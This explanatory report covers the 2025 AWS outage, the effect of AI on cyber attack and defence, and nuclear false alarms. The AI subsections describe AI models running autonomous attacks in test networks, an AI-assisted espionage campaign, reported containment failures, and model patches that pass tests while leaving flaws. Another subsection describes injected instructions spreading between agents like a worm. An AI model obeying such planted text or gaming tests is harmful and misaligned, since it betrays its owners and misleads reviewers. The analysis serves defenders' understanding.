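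The program maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), several copies of the program run independently so that the work can continue if one fails. Late on the evening of 19 October, Pacific time, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but did not check again after another copy installed a much newer list. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with its old one, and the other copy deleted the old list as part of a routine clean-up. This left DynamoDB with no address and the records in a state that none of the copies could repair.

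Connections to the database began to fail immediately, at 11:48 p.m. Engineers found the source within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. The outage continued because another system had been losing track of the physical servers in the meantime. This system has to renew a temporary claim on each server every few minutes to keep it available for new work, and it could not do so without the database. When the database returned, the system tried to renew a huge number of claims at once. This took so long that claims expired before the system had finished with them, and it queued them again.

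This is the same kind of loop as the retried card payments in the opening example. AWS calls it "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. After several attempts to fix it, they limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the machines that managed the claims. The system had caught up by 5:28 a.m.

New servers could now start, but a backlog of network settings left many of them without a working connection. Automatic health checks marked some of these as faulty, removed them from service and restored them when a later check succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the health checks, which then removed working capacity too. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal, and the capacity returned. Most services were back to normal by 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after the original fault had been repaired. Operators restored the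 last of the affected data clusters at 4:05 the next morning.

All of these programs followed fixed rules, and most were meant to make the service more reliable. AWS switched off the address program worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also decided to add a circuit breaker to the health checks, limiting how much capacity they could remove at once.

### Why repair takes longer than spread

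Many computers can copy a worm or install an update at once, without human help, but repairs often have to follow a certain order, and some have to be done by hand. After NotPetya, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. The work depended on a backup that had survived at Maersk's Ghana office. The office's internet connection was too slow to send it, and none of the staff there had a British visa. One employee carried the hard drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to London, according to Wired, quoted in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018).

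Other victims took longer to recover. A hospital group in Pennsylvania lost its most important computer systems for about a week and its administrative ones for almost a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. FedEx's European subsidiary was still doing some work by hand six weeks after the attack, and SecurityWeek reported that the subsidiary might never recover some of its data.

A failure can also disable the tools that people need to repair it. Some of CrowdStrike's customers could not reach their recovery keys. At AWS, engineers first had to repair some of their own internal tools, and a fault in the support system kept customers from reporting problems for almost three hours. An AI agent sent to fix such an outage would have the same problem if it ran on the failed system.

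The cost of a failure depends roughly on the number of machines affected, how long each is out of action and the value of its work. Suppose a worm infects 10,000 machines in ten minutes and repair takes ten days. If the worm took only one minute, the machines would be out of action for up to nine minutes longer, which would add less than 0.1% to the cost. Cutting the repair time to five days would halve the cost. Manual work can also reduce it. Maersk's shipping volume fell by only about 20% during its recovery, because staff handled the rest without their usual systems.

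A quick response matters much more when it can keep a failure small. At AWS, the claims on the servers expired gradually over more than two and a half hours. If engineers had restored the database within half an hour, fewer claims would have needed renewing, and the system might have coped. An initial delay of two hours may therefore have caused much of the twelve-hour recovery.

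## Does AI help cyber attackers faster than it helps defenders?

Maersk needed ten days to rebuild computers that the NotPetya malware had disabled almost at once. AI could widen this gap between attack and repair. It helps attackers find software flaws faster, though it also helps defenders find them first. So far AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them, which still depends on people. This favours attackers, but the number of flaws they are known to have used grew only modestly in the first half of 2026.

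### The exposure window

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. The exposure window is the time from when an exploit exists until a fix is installed. It varies by machine because owners install fixes at different times.

The credit-rating company Moody's found that the median time to repair a flaw was 87 days if attackers were already using it and 107 days if they were not (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The table compares the 87 days with a much quicker repair, counting from the day the flaw becomes public.

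| Exploit ready after | Window if repair takes 87 days | Window if repair takes 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 27 days | None |
| 7 days | 80 days | 7 days |
| 1 day | 86 days | 13 days |
| 3 hours | Almost 87 days | Almost 14 days |

Faster exploits widen the window between exploit and repair only up to a point. If repair takes 87 days, cutting the exploit time from 60 days to one adds 59 days to the window, but cutting it again to three hours adds less than one. Once exploits take hours, the window lasts almost as long as the repair, and defenders can shorten it only by repairing faster.

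The window can also open before the flaw is public, if an attacker finds it before the software's maker does. A repair can help attackers too, because it shows them where the flaw was. Google has reported that criminals use LLMs to study security updates to find these flaws, according to the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

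### What AI attackers can do in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from first surveying the network to fully controlling it, which would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was the first to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In April 2026, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

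Later models did much better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
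| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The typical successful attack took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, as reported by Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. (The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is well below that median.)

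AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work. The simulated network was also small, used no cloud services and lacked one standard Windows protection. A mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI says that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

The most important limitation is that no person or AI system investigated or responded to alarms on the network, though it did have automatic protection software. An attack that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish at about 9:30 the next morning. That may be fast enough against a company with no weekend staff but far too slow against an AI system that investigates every alarm within minutes, though AISI tested neither case.

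AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth each year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded that trend. The estimate for long tasks is uncertain because only six of AISI's test tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

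### From tests to real attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first largely AI-run espionage campaign. Illumio's *The Race to Stop AI From Turning Vulnerabilities Into Breaches* summarises Anthropic's account, in which the attackers used its model Claude to help choose targets, find and exploit flaws, and steal data. They targeted about 30 organisations, including financial firms and government agencies. Anthropic linked the attackers to the Chinese state with high confidence. Outsiders cannot easily check how much of the work the AI did, because the best evidence is in Anthropic's own records.

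The Moody's report says that AI agents can already break into systems within days. Its examples include failures to contain AI systems during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also says that no attacker is publicly known to have run a campaign on a comparable scale, which it attributes to high computing costs and restricted access to the best models.

Cost looks like the weaker of these two barriers. At $168 per network, attacking a hundred networks like AISI's would cost less than $17,000. The other, restricted access, may not last much longer. Moody's cites an AISI estimate that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the leading ones in cyber skills, down from six to ten months. If that gap holds, attackers could have a downloadable equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, which no company could switch off, by about the middle of 2027.

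### Why attackers may gain first

The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation with experts, predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term. AI can compress much of an attacker's work, such as looking for flaws and writing exploits, into fewer steps and less time. Defenders have to check alarms, coordinate several teams and install fixes without breaking anything, which is harder to speed up. They must also protect every machine, because an attacker needs only one way in.

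One flaw may be enough to let an attacker into a network, but a serious attack usually takes many more steps, and defenders may need to notice only one of them. Suppose each of the 32 steps in AISI's first range had an independent 5% chance of alerting the defenders. An attacker would then complete all 32 unnoticed only 19% of the time. Which side has the advantage therefore depends on how well the defenders watch their network and whether they act on an alarm in time.

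The rest of the argument is more convincing because it concerns the parts of the response that AI can't easily shorten, but it is still a forecast. The National Academies acknowledge that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends. They also expect that defenders could gain the advantage later, because defenders can see all of their own systems and attackers can't. AI could use that knowledge to search for flaws, repair them and watch for intruders continuously.

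### Has the time to exploitation really collapsed?

A widely used statistic probably overstates how much faster attackers have become at exploiting software flaws. Illumio, which sells software for containing break-ins, puts the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation at about ten months in 2021 and three hours in 2026, which suggests that defenders can no longer keep up. The figures come from a tracker called the Zero Day Clock and cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used. The 2026 median therefore leaves out flaws published that year that will be exploited later, which biases it toward short delays.

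Older data show how much this can distort the median. In *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, Heaton (2026) measured the delay for 1,656 flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as exploited. The median was 272 days, and 46.9% took more than a year.

The measured median delay can fall from nine months to less than a day even if attackers get no faster. Suppose a new group of flaws follows exactly the same pattern as the earlier one. A researcher who looks after 30 days finds that attackers have used 505 of the 1,656 flaws, with a median delay of between one and seven days. A researcher who looks after seven days finds 388 exploited flaws with a median delay of zero, meaning that attackers used at least half of them by the day of publication.

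Heaton's figures probably err in the other direction, because CISA began its list in late 2021, added many older flaws, and may list a flaw long after the first attack.

The security company VulnCheck groups flaws by when it first saw evidence of exploitation, which avoids most of the problem. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* reports that the median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Faster attacks may not explain the whole drop. When researchers publish many more flaws than before, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers is new, so the median falls even if attackers choose among them at random.

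The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day the flaws were published rose from 23.6% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026*. VulnCheck put the share at 23.4% in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024.

Security firms report very different shares of exploitation starting within a week of disclosure. The share is 71% in data from the security firm Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*), but 23% in Heaton's data. The firms probably count different flaws, so comparing one firm's old figure with another's new one would show nothing about AI. A fairer test would compare the share of all flaws published in each year that were exploited within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

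### More flaws, but few that attackers use

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 flaws published in 2026 by early November. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that by mid-November the number recorded had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025.

Attackers exploit very few published security flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* identifies 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number published in the same period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Some of the 495 were older flaws, so the 1.4% is not the exact share of newly published flaws that were exploited.

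The number of newly exploited flaws can rise even as the percentage exploited falls. VulnCheck counted 884 in all of 2025, an average of 442 per half-year, so 495 is an increase of about 12%. If the ratio stayed at 1.4%, attackers would start exploiting about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, 58% more than in all of 2025.

The low percentage still matters a great deal to defenders because it means they don't have to repair every flaw at once. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, a Microsoft analysis (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), also finds that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact group of flaws. But the number of flaws exploited does not measure the damage, since the Slammer worm exploited only one.

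### The defenders' case and the repair backlog

Patrick Garrity, who compiles VulnCheck's figures, argues that the best AI models have so far helped defenders more than attackers, by letting defenders strengthen software before attackers find its flaws (Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*). VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%.

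This is weak evidence about attackers. Researchers probably reported most of the 1,061 flaws to get them fixed, and criminals don't announce that they found a flaw with AI. The 1.3% is also almost the same as the general ratio of 1.4%, so it gives no reason to think AI-found flaws are especially safe or dangerous.

The better argument for the defenders is that AI has become good at finding flaws. In an academic test called CyberGym, LLMs found under 20% of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Through Project Glasswing, which also gives outside partners access to its models, Anthropic has searched for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results, which stood as follows on 2 November.

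| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

The models have found far more possible vulnerabilities than people can check. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step, and it sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without outside review.

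Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a lower count from VulnCheck, with 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 more reported. It is lower because VulnCheck used only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the figure of 629 includes every repair that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and repaired in their own products, so both understate what defenders have gained.

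Anthropic's own figures also show the backlog growing. By 22 May maintainers had repaired 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to a dashboard statement quoted on a mailing list by Openwall (2026). By November the repaired share had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number of unrepaired reports had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers were repairing about three flaws a day while about 21 new reports arrived. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even with no further reports. The actual time should be shorter, because many reports were recent and some were wrong.

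Wrong reports also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had examined 34 Anthropic reports by early November. Nineteen did not describe vulnerabilities, and six described minor ones. Anthropic claims that a much higher share of its reviewed findings, 94.2%, are real, but that percentage covers only the findings that outside firms had reviewed, a sixth of the total. It also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to repair.

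Duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,670 between September and November. Some may be repeated findings by Anthropic's own models, but Garrity had warned that other people would find the same flaws if the reports sat long enough. Another worry is that attackers with similar models could find them too and would not report them.

AI might also write the repairs, but it was not yet reliable at this when Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws for *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The models rarely closed every known way to exploit a flaw without also changing how the program behaved. Sometimes they wrote code that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The six flaws were unusually complex, and newer models may do better. The results still suggest that skipping human review would save time but introduce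 new defects.

Even a correct repair protects nobody until users install it. Anthropic's count of 629 repairs covers those that maintainers have released, which users may not have installed yet. Installation can be slow, with a median of 87 days in the Moody's figures.

### When hurried repair causes the failure

Organisations can shorten the exposure window by installing updates sooner, but every update can also break something. Suppose a company installs 200 updates a month and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious outage. It can expect one serious outage every five months. Now suppose AI doubles the number of flaws to repair, so the company installs 400 updates a month. If it halves its testing to keep up, and this doubles the risk per update, it can expect a serious outage about every five weeks.

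A series of outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 drew attention to this danger. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe the main ones:

| Date | Organisation | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | E-mail and other workplace services, partly because of a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Its network, which stopped departures across the US for more than four hours |
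| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments, because of a software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store and other services, after an internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information |

The US government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI agents had not caused its outage. Several outages in one week can look connected even if they are independent, especially once journalists are looking for more.

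The NSA outage is the only one with a reported link to AI, and the link is indirect. AI had helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and the authorities called for urgent updates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after the updates, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the network had failed during scheduled maintenance. One official's remark in an interview is weak evidence, but it is plausible that the updates caused the outage, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues report other limited outages from them.

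CISA now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within three days. That leaves little time to release an update in stages, the precaution that would have limited the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. A company could still install an urgent update on a small share of its machines in the first few hours and on the rest the next day.

### Cryptography that everyone shares

Some flaws affect so many organisations that no single repair team can deal with them. Most programs use shared libraries to encrypt data and check identities, and a flaw in one library can expose every program that relies on it. Anthropic's list of findings includes flaws in several such libraries, including OpenSSL, wolfSSL and Libgcrypt. One critical flaw in wolfSSL involved forged versions of the digital certificates that computers use to prove their identity.

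A weakness in the mathematics behind an encryption method would be much harder to repair than an error in one library's code, which its maintainers can correct. The weakness would affect every library that used the method, even those with no programming errors, so organisations would have to agree on a replacement and install it at both ends of each connection, which could take years. Attackers could also store encrypted messages now and read them once they could break the encryption.

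On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of findings by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist future quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice methods. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) describes the findings. The US standards agency NIST assessed them within days and said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it remained confident in its standards.

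The new attack therefore gives no reason to expect a sudden failure, and it would need a quantum computer to run. But it shows that AI can find weaknesses in mathematics that specialists have studied for years. Publishing the attack gave defenders time to respond, which they would not have had if a hostile state had found it first. An organisation can prepare by designing its systems so that it can replace one encryption method with another without rebuilding the rest.

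### Instructions that spread between AI agents

AI agents create a new way for an attack to spread. An agent that reads e-mails or web pages may mistake an attacker's text for instructions from its owner. If the text gets the agent to pass it on, other agents may follow it too, and the attack can spread like a computer worm without exploiting a flaw in ordinary software. The National Academies warn that deliberate manipulation can travel through automated workflows in this way.

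In simulations for *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues planted a manipulated image in one agent's memory and let up to a million agents exchange messages in pairs. Almost all the agents eventually behaved harmfully, with no further action by the attacker. The setup made this easier, because every agent ran the same model and the image was designed to mislead that model.

Such an attack grows if its loop gain, the average number of new agents that each affected agent goes on to affect, is above 1. Suppose each affected agent passes the text to 20 others before its owner resets it. If 2% of the recipients obey, 100 affected agents lead to 40 more, a gain of 0.4, and the attack dies out. If 10% obey, they lead to 200 more, a gain of 2, and the attack doubles each round. Improving the model so that only 4% obey would lower the gain to 0.8 and stop the growth.

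A monoculture, in which most agents run on one company's model, can help both attackers and defenders. Text that misleads one agent is likely to mislead many others. But if the company runs the model on its own servers, it can correct all the agents at once, without waiting for millions of users to install an update. Downloaded models can't be corrected this way, because each owner has to replace their own copy.

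## How close have false alarms come to starting a nuclear war?

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so a false warning of nuclear attack stays harmless only if someone recognises that it is false before a leader acts on it. Officers did so in all four of the best-documented cases, usually within about ten minutes. Historians still disagree about how close any of these cases came to a launch.

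### Why deterrence can depend on minutes

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. It works if enough of the defender's weapons would survive a first strike, or if the defender would fire them before the enemy's warheads arrived. Strategists call the second option launch on warning. The decision to fire then depends on radar and satellite data, because no warheads have exploded yet.

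Suppose a government rates being struck first as a loss of 100, and striking first as a loss of only 60 because the enemy can retaliate only with the weapons that survive. Waiting is better unless the chance that the enemy is about to attack exceeds 60%. If a first strike could destroy nearly all the enemy's weapons, the loss from striking first might fall to 20, and an estimated chance above 20% would be enough to justify it.

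The enemy can do the same calculation. If it fears that the other side is close to striking, it has more reason to strike, which makes the other side's fear more justified. This feedback loop is much like a bank run. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how it could multiply a small initial chance of war, and whether it could trap two rational players.

Weapons that can survive an attack weaken the loop, because striking first gains little and a government can safely wait. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* recommended such forces partly as protection against false alarms. William Odom, a military assistant in the White House, also wanted such forces in 1980. He argued in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the United States should be able to respond at a time of its own choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD", the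 US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The table shows how much of that time remains after a warning. The American figures come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), and the Soviet and Russian figures come from *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

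| Attack | Source of warning | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet land-based missiles at the US | Satellites | 25 to 30 minutes |
| Soviet land-based missiles at the US | Northern radars | About 15 minutes |
| Submarine missiles from near the US coast | Coastal radars | 3 to 7 minutes |
| US land-based missiles at the Soviet Union | Satellites | Perhaps 30 minutes |
| US land-based missiles at the Soviet Union | Radars | Up to 15 minutes |
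| Submarine missiles from the Atlantic at Moscow | Radars | Under 10 minutes |
| Submarine missiles from the Pacific at Moscow | None, as of 1995 | None |

A leader gets only part of this time to decide, because officers must first check the warning and reach the leader, and an order must then reach the missile crews. The National Security Archive quotes an estimate of three to seven minutes for a US president. A Washington Post report by David Hoffman, which Roberts (1998) reprinted in the US Senate speech *NATO Expansion*, puts the figure for a Russian president at about eight minutes.

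### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles on the way according to the National Security Archive. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had somehow reached the live display. NORAD could never reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers wrongly reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake.

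In a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how officers had detected the error. The Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command received data directly from some of the sensors as well as NORAD's processed version, and officers there noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on NORAD's display. The officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that it took eight minutes for NORAD to be confident that no attack was under way.

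Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though Carter was not aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews also went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown, however, told Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but the memo was secret and written soon after the event. Later accounts may have confused this false alarm with one the next year, when bomber crews did board their planes.

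### The faulty chip of June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater, investigated and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

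NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly changed some zeros to 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because they had no display of what they were sending. Afterwards NORAD added a display and changed the format of the test messages.

The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. The Pentagon's duty officer had called a higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack, but the usual procedure also required the command post to prepare for take-off when such a conference was called.

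In his memoirs, Robert Gates, a former White House aide, describes a false alarm from these months. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates them to 3 June 1980. The time of the calls fits the June date, and the faulty chip seems capable of producing the number 2,200, though not 250. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, so some details may have changed in the retelling.

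Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. By then, officers had never called a missile attack conference, the level that brings in the president.

### Petrov's satellite alarm of September 1983

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from computers, while the sensors worked correctly. The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the satellite system itself. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from this new system. Shortly after midnight, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The satellite's designers had chosen its shallow viewing angle to keep out reflected sunlight.

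The alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000). Petrov took less than five minutes to decide that it was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he didn't entirely trust the new system. RFE/RL adds that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. This was weak evidence so early, because the radars could detect missiles only in about the last 15 minutes of flight.

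Physics Today probably exaggerates the danger when it writes that the 1983 alarm nearly led to nuclear war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and several levels of command stood between him and the Soviet leadership. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, says that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory before launching. If Soviet leaders would have kept to that rule, the worst likely result was the "preliminary command" that Chatham House describes, which would have prepared the system to pass on a launch order. That command would have removed one of the remaining barriers to a launch, so preventing it during a tense period was still valuable.

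### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. Its speed, altitude and discarded parts made it resemble a Trident, a US submarine-launched missile, on Russian radar. It was flying away from Russia, but a nuclear explosion high on that path could have blinded the radars ahead of a larger attack. An attack could therefore begin with a single missile, so Petrov's inference from the small number of missiles would not always be safe.

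Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but its letter never reached the radar crews. Hoffman reports that the crews risked a reprimand for a false alarm but feared the threat was real, so they reported an unidentified missile. The general on duty passed the alert on because he did not want to be blamed for a disaster.

Russian satellites showed no launches from the US missile fields, so no land-based missiles appeared to be following the supposed blinding attack. But the satellites could not rule out more missiles from submarines, and Russian officers reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert, longer than the eight minutes a Russian president would have had to decide how to respond.

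President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the device for authorising a launch, for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects very different judgements of the danger. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig rated it 3 out of 10, doubted that the alarm had reached Yeltsin that day, and thought it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. CISAC's *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It* says that the alarm did reach Yeltsin, but only after officers had identified the rocket.

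The sceptics have the stronger case, because Russian leaders would have had to start a nuclear war over a single missile that was flying away from Russia. What Yeltsin saw, and when, remains unclear. Russia handled the next such case better. In January 1999 it detected another Norwegian research rocket and correctly judged it harmless, as the Jamestown Foundation reported.

### What an alarm is worth

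Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and the system detects 99.9% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over ten million days, there would be about 10 attacks, nearly all of them detected, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of alarms would therefore be real attacks.

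The assumed rate of false alarms is generous. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences to assess possible threats to North America. Four of these led to the more serious threat assessment conference, or about one every 137 days. At that rate, with the same chance of attack, fewer than one in 7,000 such alarms would be real.

A second sensor makes alarms much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first's. If it is as accurate as the first, both give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. Over ten million days, that means 0.1 false double alarms and almost 10 real ones, so a double alarm means a real attack about 99% of the time. But if both sensors have to agree, the system misses about 0.2% of attacks, up from 0.1%. Schelling described this trade-off in *The strategy of conflict* (1960). A warning system can mistake a seagull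 for an attacking plane or a plane for a seagull, and on a fixed budget, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

Most of the benefit disappears if the sensors share even a few of their errors.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that also appear on the second | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 99% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
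| All | 1% |

In November 1979 three command posts saw the same false attack because NORAD's computer had sent it to all of them, so their matching displays were not independent confirmation. The error would have been much harder to detect if the Pentagon had received only what NORAD sent. Sensors can fail in the same way at once if they use the same software or data, or if their readings pass through one AI model. The US system therefore combines satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine with radars that track the missile itself. After 1983 the Soviet Union added a satellite that viewed the US missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not cause false alarms from both angles at once.

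In a lesser-known false alarm on 3 October 1979, a radar on the US west coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine missile would land off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes listening to the call and wondering how to use the four or five minutes left. The duty officer decided not to raise the alert because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

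The calculation also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. If leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at one in 1,000, they should conclude that a single alarm from the system in the example is 91% likely to be real. But if their fear is exaggerated and the true chance is still one in a million, the alarm is 99% likely to be false. Reciprocal fear is also dangerous because it makes false alarms more convincing.

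### Good safeguards or good luck?

Brown told Carter that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". The four cases support this view. Officers looked for independent evidence and reached the right conclusion each time, even in 1983, when relations were very bad. In three of the four cases, satellites correctly showed that no land-based missiles were coming, as a study for the Cato Institute points out.

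Four false alarms that ended safely are too few to show that the risk was small. If each of these alarms had carried a 10% chance of causing a launch, all four would still have ended safely 66% of the time. At 25% each, all four would have ended safely 32% of the time. Judging from what is known about the procedures, the true risk was probably far lower, because a launch required several more decisions.

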